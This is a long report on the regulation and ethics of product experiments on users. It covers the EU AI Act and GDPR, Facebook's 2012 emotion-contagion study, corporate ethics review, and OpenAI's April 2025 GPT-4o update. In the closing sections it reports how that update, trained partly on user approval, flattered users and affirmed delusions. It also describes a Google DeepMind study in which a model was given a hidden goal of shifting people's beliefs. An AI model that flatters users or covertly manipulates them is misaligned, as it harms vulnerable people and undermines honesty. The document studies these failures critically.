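The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does require permission and consent for some experiments. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests "in real-world conditions" of systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their intended use. Annex III lists those uses, which include sorting job applicants, grading students and assessing people's creditworthiness. The articles let a developer try out such a system before it goes on the market. Outside the special test environments that regulators run, called sandboxes, the developer must:

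- give a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place, and get its approval (30 days without an answer count as approval, unless national law says otherwise);
- register the test in an EU database;
- finish within six months, with one possible extension of up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why;
- protect people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability;
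- ensure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions;
- obtain informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement.

To get informed consent under Article 61, the developer must first tell people the test's purpose, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. People can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and those who withdraw can have their personal data deleted. The developer must document the consent and give participants a copy. The authority can demand information and inspect the test, and the developer must report serious incidents to it.

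A university researcher would recognize most of Article 60's requirements, but they rarely apply to a general chatbot. Making a chatbot blunter or changing how it discusses ethics does not give it one of the uses listed in Annex III. A version that the company intended to influence how people vote would have a listed use. Article 60 is also about systems that are not yet on the market, while most A/B tests change a product that people already use.

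Under the Act, most provisions were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the main duties for Annex III systems until December 2027 at the latest. The amendments would also open real-world testing to AI in some regulated products, such as machinery. Neither change would bring an ordinary chatbot under Article 60.

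Under the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties concern the model as a whole and do not require the developer to get users' consent or an authority's approval for each test.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, one that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

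A company can break the ban without intending to distort anyone's behavior, if its system has that effect. This matters for A/B tests that select for engagement, because the winning version may keep users by exploiting their loneliness or guilt. The ban's other conditions must also be met, however, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A chatbot that openly gives its reasons is unlikely to break the ban. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

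### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to far more experiments than the AI Act's testing rules. A company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU must follow the GDPR whenever it handles their personal data. This data includes users' conversations and records of which version of the chatbot each account received.

The company needs a legal basis for using the data. For product tests, it will often rely on its "legitimate interests", a basis that is valid only if the processing is necessary and the users' own interests do not override the company's. It must tell users what it uses their data for, and they can object. But these rules govern the use of data, so a privacy notice that mentions "testing and improvement" may satisfy much of the duty to inform without telling users that they are in an experiment.

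Stricter rules cover data that reveals a person's health, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs. A company generally needs explicit consent to use such data unless another exception applies, such as one in EU or national law for scientific research. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that these rules can also cover data that reveals such facts only indirectly. Conversations about ethics will often reveal sensitive facts in this way.

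If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must assess that risk in writing before the processing starts. This assessment is the closest the GDPR comes to ethics review, but the company does it itself. It must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards. The authorities can order a company to stop the processing and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

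An A/B test can affect users' privacy even if the company collects nothing it was not already collecting. Felten (2015) makes this point about Facebook in *Privacy and A/B Experiments*. An experiment can reveal something new about a person from the same kinds of data. Login records and chats show what a user does, but if the company also varies how the chatbot argues, it may learn which users give way under pressure.

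According to Schroeder, privacy regulators in Britain and France made inquiries about Facebook's experiment under the older rules, and the British regulator contacted its Irish counterpart because Facebook had its European headquarters in Dublin.

### Which laws the example test would trigger

The company in the example test would not need an authority's approval under the AI Act, because a chatbot that disputes people's moral opinions has no high-risk use. The ban on manipulation probably wouldn't apply either, because the new version is open about its disagreement and its reasons. If the chatbot instead invented facts about the woman's father to make her feel guilty, and this significantly harmed her or her father, the company could be in breach of the ban.

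The FTC has authority over the company, but the test as described breaks no specific rule. The FTC would need a misleading statement or a substantial injury to bring a case. If the companion-chatbot laws cover a general chatbot, the company would have to keep the safeguards they require in both arms of the test.

The GDPR would apply if any of the users were in the EU. The company would need a legal basis for processing their data, and probably explicit consent for the survey of moral views. It would almost certainly have to assess the risks in writing first, since it would be handling sensitive data on a very large scale. The woman's messages also contain health data about her father, who has not consented.

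Only the state laws in Maryland and Virginia might force the company to put the test through ethics review. Maryland has about 6 million residents. If a third of them used the chatbot every week, assigning a random 1% of users to each arm would put about 20,000 Maryland residents in each. The test would probably count as nonexempt research under the federal definitions that Maryland uses, so the company would need IRB approval and either informed consent or a waiver from the board. The company could dispute that it conducts research in either state, or it could exclude both states' users and still have almost 12 million people in each arm.

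## What did companies build after the Facebook experiment of 2012?

The law rarely requires companies to submit their experiments to an ethics board, so most review is voluntary. The best-known process is Facebook's, announced in 2014 after the public learned that the company had experimented on users' emotions. Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind have their own review processes, and a few companies have used outside boards.

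### The emotion experiment

A Facebook user's friends usually write more than one person can read, so a ranking algorithm selects which of their posts appear in the user's news feed. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook changed this selection for 689,003 people, picked at random from those who used the site in English. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results with Cornell researchers Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014).

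Facebook ran two experiments at the same time. In one, its software withheld from users' feeds some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and in the other, some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Users could still find the missing posts on the friend's own page, and the experiments did not affect direct messages.

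Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so omitting a tenth of the positive posts removes about twice as many posts as omitting a tenth of the negative ones. Each experiment therefore had its own comparison group, which also saw altered feeds, with a similar share of posts omitted at random.

The researchers measured emotion with a program that checked users' own posts against lists of positive and negative words and counted the matches, so no researcher had to read the posts. It processed more than 3 million posts containing 122 million words. The table compares each experimental group with its comparison group. The two middle columns give the difference, in percentage points, in the share of a user's words that were positive or negative.

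| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 | 96.7% of the comparison group's |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 | 99.7% of the comparison group's |

When Facebook withheld positive posts, users wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest of the four effects on emotional words was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in any one person. Facebook could detect it because about 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted that week.

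The effect on how much people wrote was larger. They wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were missing, which a company that depends on its users' posts would want to know. Kramer and his coauthors present the experiment as one of the tests Facebook continually runs on its ranking algorithm, this one to see whether emotional posts are more engaging. The same week of data was used for both a product test and a paper on human psychology.

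The small average changes suggest that most users came to no harm, but they can't rule out harm to a few. An average shift of one word per thousand could mean that everyone changed slightly, or that a few people changed a lot and nearly everyone else stayed the same. Word counts are also an indirect measure of mood. And if about 620,000 people posted during the week, roughly 69,000 of those selected did not, so the experiment measured nothing about them, including anyone who felt too low to post.

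### Why no board reviewed it

As Grimmelmann points out, neither Facebook nor the academics got approval from an IRB. Hancock and Guillory were both at Cornell when the experiment ran, but Cornell's IRB decided that the project was outside its remit. University spokesperson John Carberry told The Cornell Daily Sun (*Cornell Professor Involved in Facebook Study Affecting 700,000 Unknowing Users*, 2014) that the board did not consider Hancock directly engaged in human research. He and Guillory had joined initial discussions and analyzed results but had not collected data. According to the university's media statement, quoted in the trade article *Special Report*, they had no access to user data either.

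That conclusion fits the federal guidance, under which an institution's engagement in research depends mainly on whether its researchers deal with subjects or hold their identifiable data. But the paper's note on author contributions lists all three authors as having designed the research. If the note is right, two Cornell researchers helped design an experiment on 689,003 people, and under the guidance that alone did not require Cornell to review the plan.

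The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014 and drew an outcry within weeks. In July the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The journal required authors to follow the Common Rule. Verma reasoned that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish the paper. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

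The expression of concern warned readers, but the paper remained in the literature. Verma's reasoning shows how no institution took responsibility for ethics review. Facebook relied on its Data Use Policy, Cornell relied on the fact that Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes, and the journal relied on Cornell's decision and the limits of the Common Rule. No ethics board had weighed the risk to users before the experiment began.

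### IRB laundering

Grimmelmann calls this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution, such as a university, outsources enough of the work to an unregulated one to evade IRB review and informed consent. He considers stopping it the most urgent task in regulating social media research, because otherwise the existing rules for academics would unravel.

Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry complained to the Federal Trade Commission and Maryland's attorney general, and also sent two letters about the academic side of the study. In one, they told PNAS that the paper did not comply with the journal's policy. In the other, to the federal research ethics office, they questioned how Cornell's board had handled the collaboration. Techdirt quotes Grimmelmann as explaining that researchers at federally funded universities cannot escape their obligations by passing everything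 through a private company.

"Laundering" implies a motive, but Facebook and Cornell could have divided the work for innocent reasons. Only Facebook could change its news feed, and it had good privacy reasons to keep users' data to itself. The loophole exists regardless of intent. Roig, an expert quoted in *Special Report*, expected the case to make IRBs more alert to proposals in which researchers say they will only analyze data.

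Closing the loophole would protect the standards of academic research more than it would protect users. If Cornell had insisted on reviewing the study and refused it, Facebook could have run the same experiment without Hancock and Guillory, and the public would have been less likely to hear about it.

### How its defenders justified it

Kramer and his coauthors argued in the paper that users had given informed consent to the research by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy, as everyone who opens an account does. This is the weakest of the defenses, because these users didn't know there was a study. Grimmelmann also objected that nothing in the user agreement warned people they might become test subjects.

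Hancock made a better argument when he told The Atlantic, as The Cornell Daily Sun reports, that consent is a bedrock principle but researchers can do without it when a test carries minimal risk. Facebook filters everyone's feed all the time, and a week with somewhat fewer cheerful or gloomy posts is hard to distinguish from an ordinary week. An IRB might well have agreed, but it might also have asked for a debriefing, in which researchers tell people afterwards what they did and why. Facebook's users instead found out from the published paper and the press, more than two years later.

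Under the Common Rule, a board decides whether to waive consent, and it has to consider more than the level of risk. The researchers also learned from the experiment itself that the effects were small. In January 2012 they were testing whether emotions spread through the news feed, and a reviewer would have had to ask what would happen to vulnerable users if emotions did spread.

Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, defended the study's purpose in *Research at Facebook*. He explained that studies in 2011 had suggested that friends' positive posts made people feel bad, and that the company wanted to check this and see whether it should change anything. Facebook's own results suggested the opposite. Checking for a possible harm is a respectable reason for a company to experiment, since ignoring it would have been worse.

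Others thought the critics had the ethics wrong. Dingwall (2014), in *On the Ethics of Facebook*, questioned the criticism of the company and described the effect on users as small but detectable. In a newspaper op-ed excerpted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Meyer and a coauthor addressed the broader objection to experimenting on people without their consent. They called the outrage misguided and attributed it to a kind of moral illusion.

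The op-ed also defended OkCupid's experiment with false compatibility reports. That experiment is harder to defend as ordinary filtering because OkCupid misreported its own prediction to users, whereas Facebook left posts out of a feed that was always incomplete. The possible harm was modest, since users could talk to each other and lose interest, but they relied on the site for the information it had falsified.

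*Ethical Culture Clashes in Social Media Research* (Grimmelmann, 2015) offers an explanation for why both stories spread so widely. Academics design experiences for research participants, and companies design them for users, who do not always think about how deliberate that design is. A Facebook engineer could therefore regard the emotion experiment as routine work, while a psychologist saw a study without consent and many users learned for the first time that Facebook could adjust the feed.

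### Facebook's review process

Schroepfer conceded that Facebook should have considered ways to study the question without an experiment, had a wider and more senior group review the plan, and explained the study better. He did not list failing to ask users for consent as a mistake. The framework he announced in October 2014 followed from his admission about review and covered both internal work and research that Facebook might publish.

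Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, describes how the process worked two years later:

1. All new employees learn the company's policies on data access and privacy. Anyone who conducts research also attends a training course on the review program.
2. An employee who wants to start a study proposes it to a research lead, an expert in the subject who has had training in research ethics. This step applies to all research at Facebook.
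3. The research lead decides how much review the proposal needs. Most proposals are for standard product improvements, such as changing the size or color of a button, and the lead can approve these quickly.
4. The lead sends a proposal to an extended review group if it focuses on a particular population, such as people of a certain age, or on a topic that people may consider deeply personal. The lead can also send any other proposal, and Jackman says that the company tends to include too many rather than too few.
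5. The group compares the study's potential benefits with its costs and risks. Benefits include improvements for users and contributions to general knowledge. Risks include effects on vulnerable people and any privacy or security problems that Facebook's separate privacy program has not already examined. The group often consults other experts, some of them from outside the company.
6. Research begins only when the whole group agrees that the benefits are "clear and present" and that the researchers have dealt with the potential downsides.

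The group has five members with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. All five are employees, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*. Jackman cited to the magazine a suicide prevention program, which Facebook launched the same week, as an example of a project sensitive enough to need further review.

Facebook's review process is in some ways stricter than an IRB's. An IRB can approve a study by majority vote, while at Facebook one doubtful member can hold up a study. The research lead also has to look at every proposal, including product tests that would never go to a university IRB.

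However, the criteria are more favorable to the company than an IRB's would be. Jackman lists benefits to Facebook alongside benefits to its users and to society, so a study could be justified partly because it helps the business. An IRB would give no weight to that benefit and would have to consider consent, which isn't among the criteria Jackman describes.

The emotion experiment would have gone to the fuller review under the 2014 rules for two reasons. Schroepfer gave emotions as his example of deeply personal content, and he also required further review of any collaboration with academics. Under the second rule, oddly, a study that Facebook runs with a university gets more scrutiny than an identical one it runs alone. Jackman's account does not include that rule. Without it, whether a proposal gets the fuller review depends largely on how a research lead classifies it. Kramer's experiment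 could be described as a test of the ranking algorithm or as a study of human emotion, and a lead who accepted the first description could have approved it alone.

### Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research, the company's research division, formed its Ethics Review Program in 2013, before the controversy over the Facebook experiment. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes it as an internal program that offers guidance, education and reviews to Microsoft teams doing academic research. The program also supports an IRB, which has been registered with OHRP since 2017. Registration puts the board on a federal list, but it does not extend the Common Rule to studies that Microsoft pays for itself.

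*Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how Microsoft developed an ethics review system for researchers who study people on the web. Tsai, a privacy manager at Microsoft, and her colleagues surveyed 358 research papers to identify the methods these researchers use, and organized the ethics framework around them. They then built a submission system, tested it with 14 users, and checked how well it matched the federal regulations. Such a small trial can reveal confusing questions in a form, but it cannot show whether reviewers catch risky studies. Still, the work suggests that a company can adapt ethics review to online research while taking the federal rules into account.

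The program is still operating. Microsoft Research updated its description in July 2025 and added questions to help researchers consider the effects of using a particular dataset. The program's stated remit is still academic research, so a team that compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which to ship, with no plan to publish, would seem to fall outside it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC). *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes it as run within the company but staffed and chaired by outside academics. The committee approved the paper's study, in which groups of four played online games involving a shared resource. The 4,952 participants were paid volunteers who gave informed consent.

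The committee also reviews much smaller projects. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) reports a pilot in which 30 volunteers, all recruited through the company's internal messaging channels, tried two ways of moderating a chatbot's output. The paper gives the committee's decision as a "favorable opinion" and includes its reference number. Ethics review is useful even for a pilot this small because employees can find it hard to refuse a request from colleagues. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, describes this as a possible form of coercion that AI researchers in industry should watch for.

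The most revealing example is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India under the committee's supervision. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one arm, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control arm read information cards that also favored one side. Participants then chose whether to act on their final view, including by committing money.

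Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change people's beliefs and behavior, which is close to what a test of a more argumentative chatbot would measure. They took much greater precautions than Facebook had, keeping the stakes low because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment on people. Afterwards, they debriefed every participant with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding.

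All three studies used recruited participants, and none changed a product for users who had not signed up. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a different procedure for releasing products, in which a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases and monitoring afterward draws on user feedback and logs. In a launch review, the company judges whether a model is fit to release, which is a different question from whether it is acceptable to give two versions of a model to people who don't know about the comparison.

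HuBREC is more independent than Facebook's group because its outside academics can object to a study without risking their jobs. But Google DeepMind runs it, so it is still internal review. Koster and colleagues say outsiders both staff and chair the committee, whereas Akbulut and colleagues mention only independent chairs. Neither paper explains who appoints the members or whether the company can overrule them. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, mentions an Institutional Review Committee there dating from 2019, which may be HuBREC or an earlier committee.

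### Outside boards at 23andMe and Fitbit

Meyer reported in 2020 that 23andMe and the fitness-tracker company Fitbit voluntarily sent some of their studies to outside boards. Both companies handled health data and had reasons to want credibility with scientists, so their practice may not carry over to a company tuning a chatbot's tone.

Members of an outside board don't report to the company's managers, but the board's income still comes from companies that submit studies. A company can also easily stop using an outside board. Google has owned Fitbit since 2021, and 23andMe went through bankruptcy in 2025, so older accounts of either business are poor evidence of what it does now.

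### Coverage, power and openness

The processes differ most in whether they cover ordinary product tests. They are more alike in how little they publish.

| Process | Ordinary product tests | Power to stop a study | Published decisions | Latest evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Covered, usually by a research lead's quick approval | The group can keep a study from starting | None described | Jackman's account of June 2016 |
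| Microsoft Research | Apparently not covered; the program is for academic research | Its IRB can refuse studies under the Common Rule; its power over other studies is not described | None described | Program description updated in July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Known cases are all studies with recruited participants | It approves studies in advance; its power over running studies is not described | Only in researchers' papers | Manipulation study of March 2026 |
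| Outside boards for 23andMe and Fitbit | Only if the company submits them | A board can refuse, but without a law behind it the company can go ahead | None described | Meyer's account of 2020 |

There is therefore evidence from 2025 or 2026 that Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's processes were operating. Facebook's may well have continued under its parent company, Meta, but a description from 2016 is too old to confirm that.

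An IRB can also suspend a study that is already running, which matters when a company learns about harms only after thousands of users have used the new version. A company can stop its own test at any time, and Facebook's engineers could have restored the normal feed in minutes, but the public descriptions include no reviewer with the authority to make them do so.

All these bodies are hard to judge because they do not publish their decisions. A paper may mention that HuBREC approved the study, but there is no public record of the studies it refuses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a strict committee from one that approves everything. A yearly count of proposals, refusals and required changes would help a great deal without revealing product plans.

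Published papers often don't say whether a study had an ethics review. McKee used a language model to check every paper at two large AI conferences, NeurIPS in 2021–2022 and AAAI in 2021–2023. Roughly 9% involved collecting data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethical review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI), and 17.5% reported that participants had consented. Some researchers surely got a review and did not mention it, and the count includes universities as well as companies. But AI researchers clearly had no settled habit of reporting ethics review, and these reports are one of the few ways that outsiders can see a company's decisions.

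### Whose interests the reviewers serve

The main criticism of these bodies is that their members work for the company whose experiments they judge. At a 2016 meeting on Facebook's review process, Rey Junco, a professor of education and human-computer interaction at Iowa State University, said, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired." MIT Technology Review, which reported the remark, asked how the five employees would separate the company's interests from those of the research subjects or the public. Junco also wanted Facebook to emphasize consent more, so that users could decide what to take part in.

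Dismissal is the most obvious pressure on an employee who reviews studies, but there are others. The employee may own company stock or have friends on the team that proposed the study, and will probably have to work with that team again. McKee recommends that reviewers have no conflicting interest in the results, such as a financial one. Most employees of a technology company would have trouble meeting that standard. University boards have this problem too, since most of their members work for an institution that wants grants and publications. But a university rarely earns money directly from the findings of a psychology experiment, while a company runs product tests to improve its product.

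The companies reply that rules written for academic research do not fit their work. Jackman and her colleague Lauri Kanerva argue in a law review article that existing ethical guidelines do not always address what industry researchers face, and that companies should develop their own principles based on the values in law and ethics. Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process* summarizes the article. Jackman told the 2016 meeting that much of Facebook's research is of a type that academic boards generally exempt.

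Sending every change in a button's color to a full board would leave the board less time for difficult cases. McKee also notes a common complaint that American IRBs care more about procedure than about ethical substance. A company board can consider things that an IRB should leave aside. Facebook's group counts benefits to society, and its criteria don't prevent it from asking how a successful technique might later affect public debate.

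Jackman's point about exemptions applies less to the hidden experiments that worry critics than to surveys. Those experiments are the least likely to qualify, because the exemption for benign interventions requires participants to agree beforehand.

A poor fit between IRB rules and product work is a reason to change what reviewers look at and how fast they work, but not a reason to make all of them employees. Google DeepMind's committee shows that a company can bring in outside academics and still get studies approved. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews* praised Facebook's process as an important step forward, and the forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, called the account of it a valuable model for other researchers. The process probably is a valuable model for sorting many proposals quickly, but its independence is much harder to defend.

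### The example test under each process

Suppose the company in the example test had adopted one of these processes before it gave 12 million people a chatbot that disputes their moral opinions.

Under Facebook's rules of 2016, a research lead would have to look at the plan. Because the company wants to choose between two versions of a model, the lead could call the test a standard product improvement and approve it alone. But many people would consider a conversation about whether to visit an ill father deeply personal, so a careful lead would send the plan to the group of five. The group could ask for safeguards, such as keeping the new version away from users who seem to be in crisis. It could also consider how the test might affect the father. The company's interest in a better product would count in favor of going ahead, and the group would not have to ask whether users had consented.

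Microsoft's program would cover the test if the company's researchers wanted to publish a paper on how people respond to moral disagreement from an AI. If they only wanted to pick a version, the program probably would not cover it, although the woman and her father would go through the same thing in both cases.

Google DeepMind's committee would be well placed to judge the plan because it has supervised a study of how a model changes people's beliefs. The company could recruit volunteers for a smaller version and debrief them at the end, as Akbulut and colleagues did, but it would learn less about how people behave when they bring their own problems to the chatbot. If it ran a live test instead, it might treat the new model as a product launch and never ask the committee.

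An outside board might insist on consent or a debriefing, but the company could still run the test without the board's approval unless a law such as Maryland's applied.

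## How do AI companies test behavior changes on users now?

OpenAI treats its A/B tests of new ChatGPT versions as a check on the model. Its published release steps do not include an ethics review of the tests themselves. Facebook set up a review of that kind after its emotion experiment.

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update failed publicly, and OpenAI published two explanations within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the decision in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously.

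### The steps before a release

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe. OpenAI described its release process at the time in this order:

1. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, cover math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.
2. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well carry out the spot checks, or "vibe checks". They rely partly on taste, and they look for problems that the automated tests and the A/B test might miss.
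3. Safety evaluations look mainly for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model. They also cover its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For the most capable models, OpenAI adds tests for severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company attack the model.
4. A small number of users get the model in an A/B test.

OpenAI could block a launch over a bad result in its safety evaluations. It also measured hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It had no release test for sycophancy, although sycophancy was against its Model Spec. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

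### A reward for being liked

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user also made the sycophancy worse.

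Engineers had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the failure once they were combined. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the failure had a simpler explanation: training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI gave some of its users the handful of candidate versions that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

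By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that tracking usage was controversial when the company began doing it in early 2023, because researchers didn't see why it mattered whether people used their demonstrations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defends the measure by saying that people return when ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

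OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, and then counted thumbs-up ratings in A/B tests as evidence that a model was good. If users tend to reward flattery, this biases both the training and the test, so a model that has learned to flatter is likely to score well. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

OpenAI's two explanations do not give the number of users in the test or how long it ran, and they do not mention telling those users about it.

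### Why OpenAI released it anyway

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result, but the employees' account makes it harder to call the release an oversight.

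The accounts also differ on timing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the team's check after the A/B test, while OpenAI lists spot checks before it. Either way, managers had both the testers' doubts and the good A/B results when they decided.

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back HH, an update with good scores, because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It released HH because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The choice was not absurd, because outsiders cannot easily check a tester's sense that something is off, and a company that always deferred to it would let a few employees' taste decide what hundreds of millions of people get. However, OpenAI employed these testers to catch problems that did not show up in the scores, and its process gave them no power to stop a launch. The company now says it made the wrong call.

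### The rollback, and the version that replaced HH

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about its flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Other exchanges were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

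By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so HH could reach far more people in a few days than a small A/B test would.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

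An A/B test can miss a gradual drift toward flattery because it compares a candidate with the version that users already have. If that version is already too flattering, a candidate can match it and still be a bad model. Several small steps toward flattery could each pass the test. To detect the drift, a company has to measure sycophancy directly or compare candidates with an older version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. These cases don't show how much harm HH did in the few days it was available, because ChatGPT went on affirming some users' delusions through the spring and summer. They also don't show how many of the people would have had a crisis anyway. But some of the people in these cases came back to ChatGPT every day for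 many hours, and an A/B test that counted return visits would have recorded them as successes.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI committed itself to a long list of changes in its two explanations. The ones that bear on testing are:

- It would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
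- It would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.
- In some cases, it would let users opt in to an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises are mostly about improving release decisions. Only the alpha phase would let users choose whether to try an unreleased model. OpenAI did not promise to tell people when they were in an A/B test or to let anyone outside the company review a test beforehand.

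In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not had them independently verified. The brief also asked who had authorized the April release, what scores a model needed for deployment, and how OpenAI had informed the users who received the harmful responses.

### What OpenAI has done since

A week later, OpenAI published firmer evidence in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users.

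The testing improved as well as the model, because OpenAI was now using an A/B test to look for something harmful that users might like. But the figures are still the company's own, and the scoring could have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings. If OpenAI used similar scores to train the model and to evaluate it, the model could have learned to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects while keeping subtler kinds.

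In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a further update, which it had developed with more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that, in sensitive conversations, the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released in September 2026. Outsiders can use it to check a model without relying on OpenAI's private tests.

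The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. He wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This target gives the product team a reason to favor candidates like HH, though it does not make another HH inevitable.

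State investigations may reveal more about how companies test behavior changes. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### The well-being council

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside advisers that includes researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions, so the council cannot block a launch or an experiment.

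Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported that the council started with eight members. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six and did not explain the difference.

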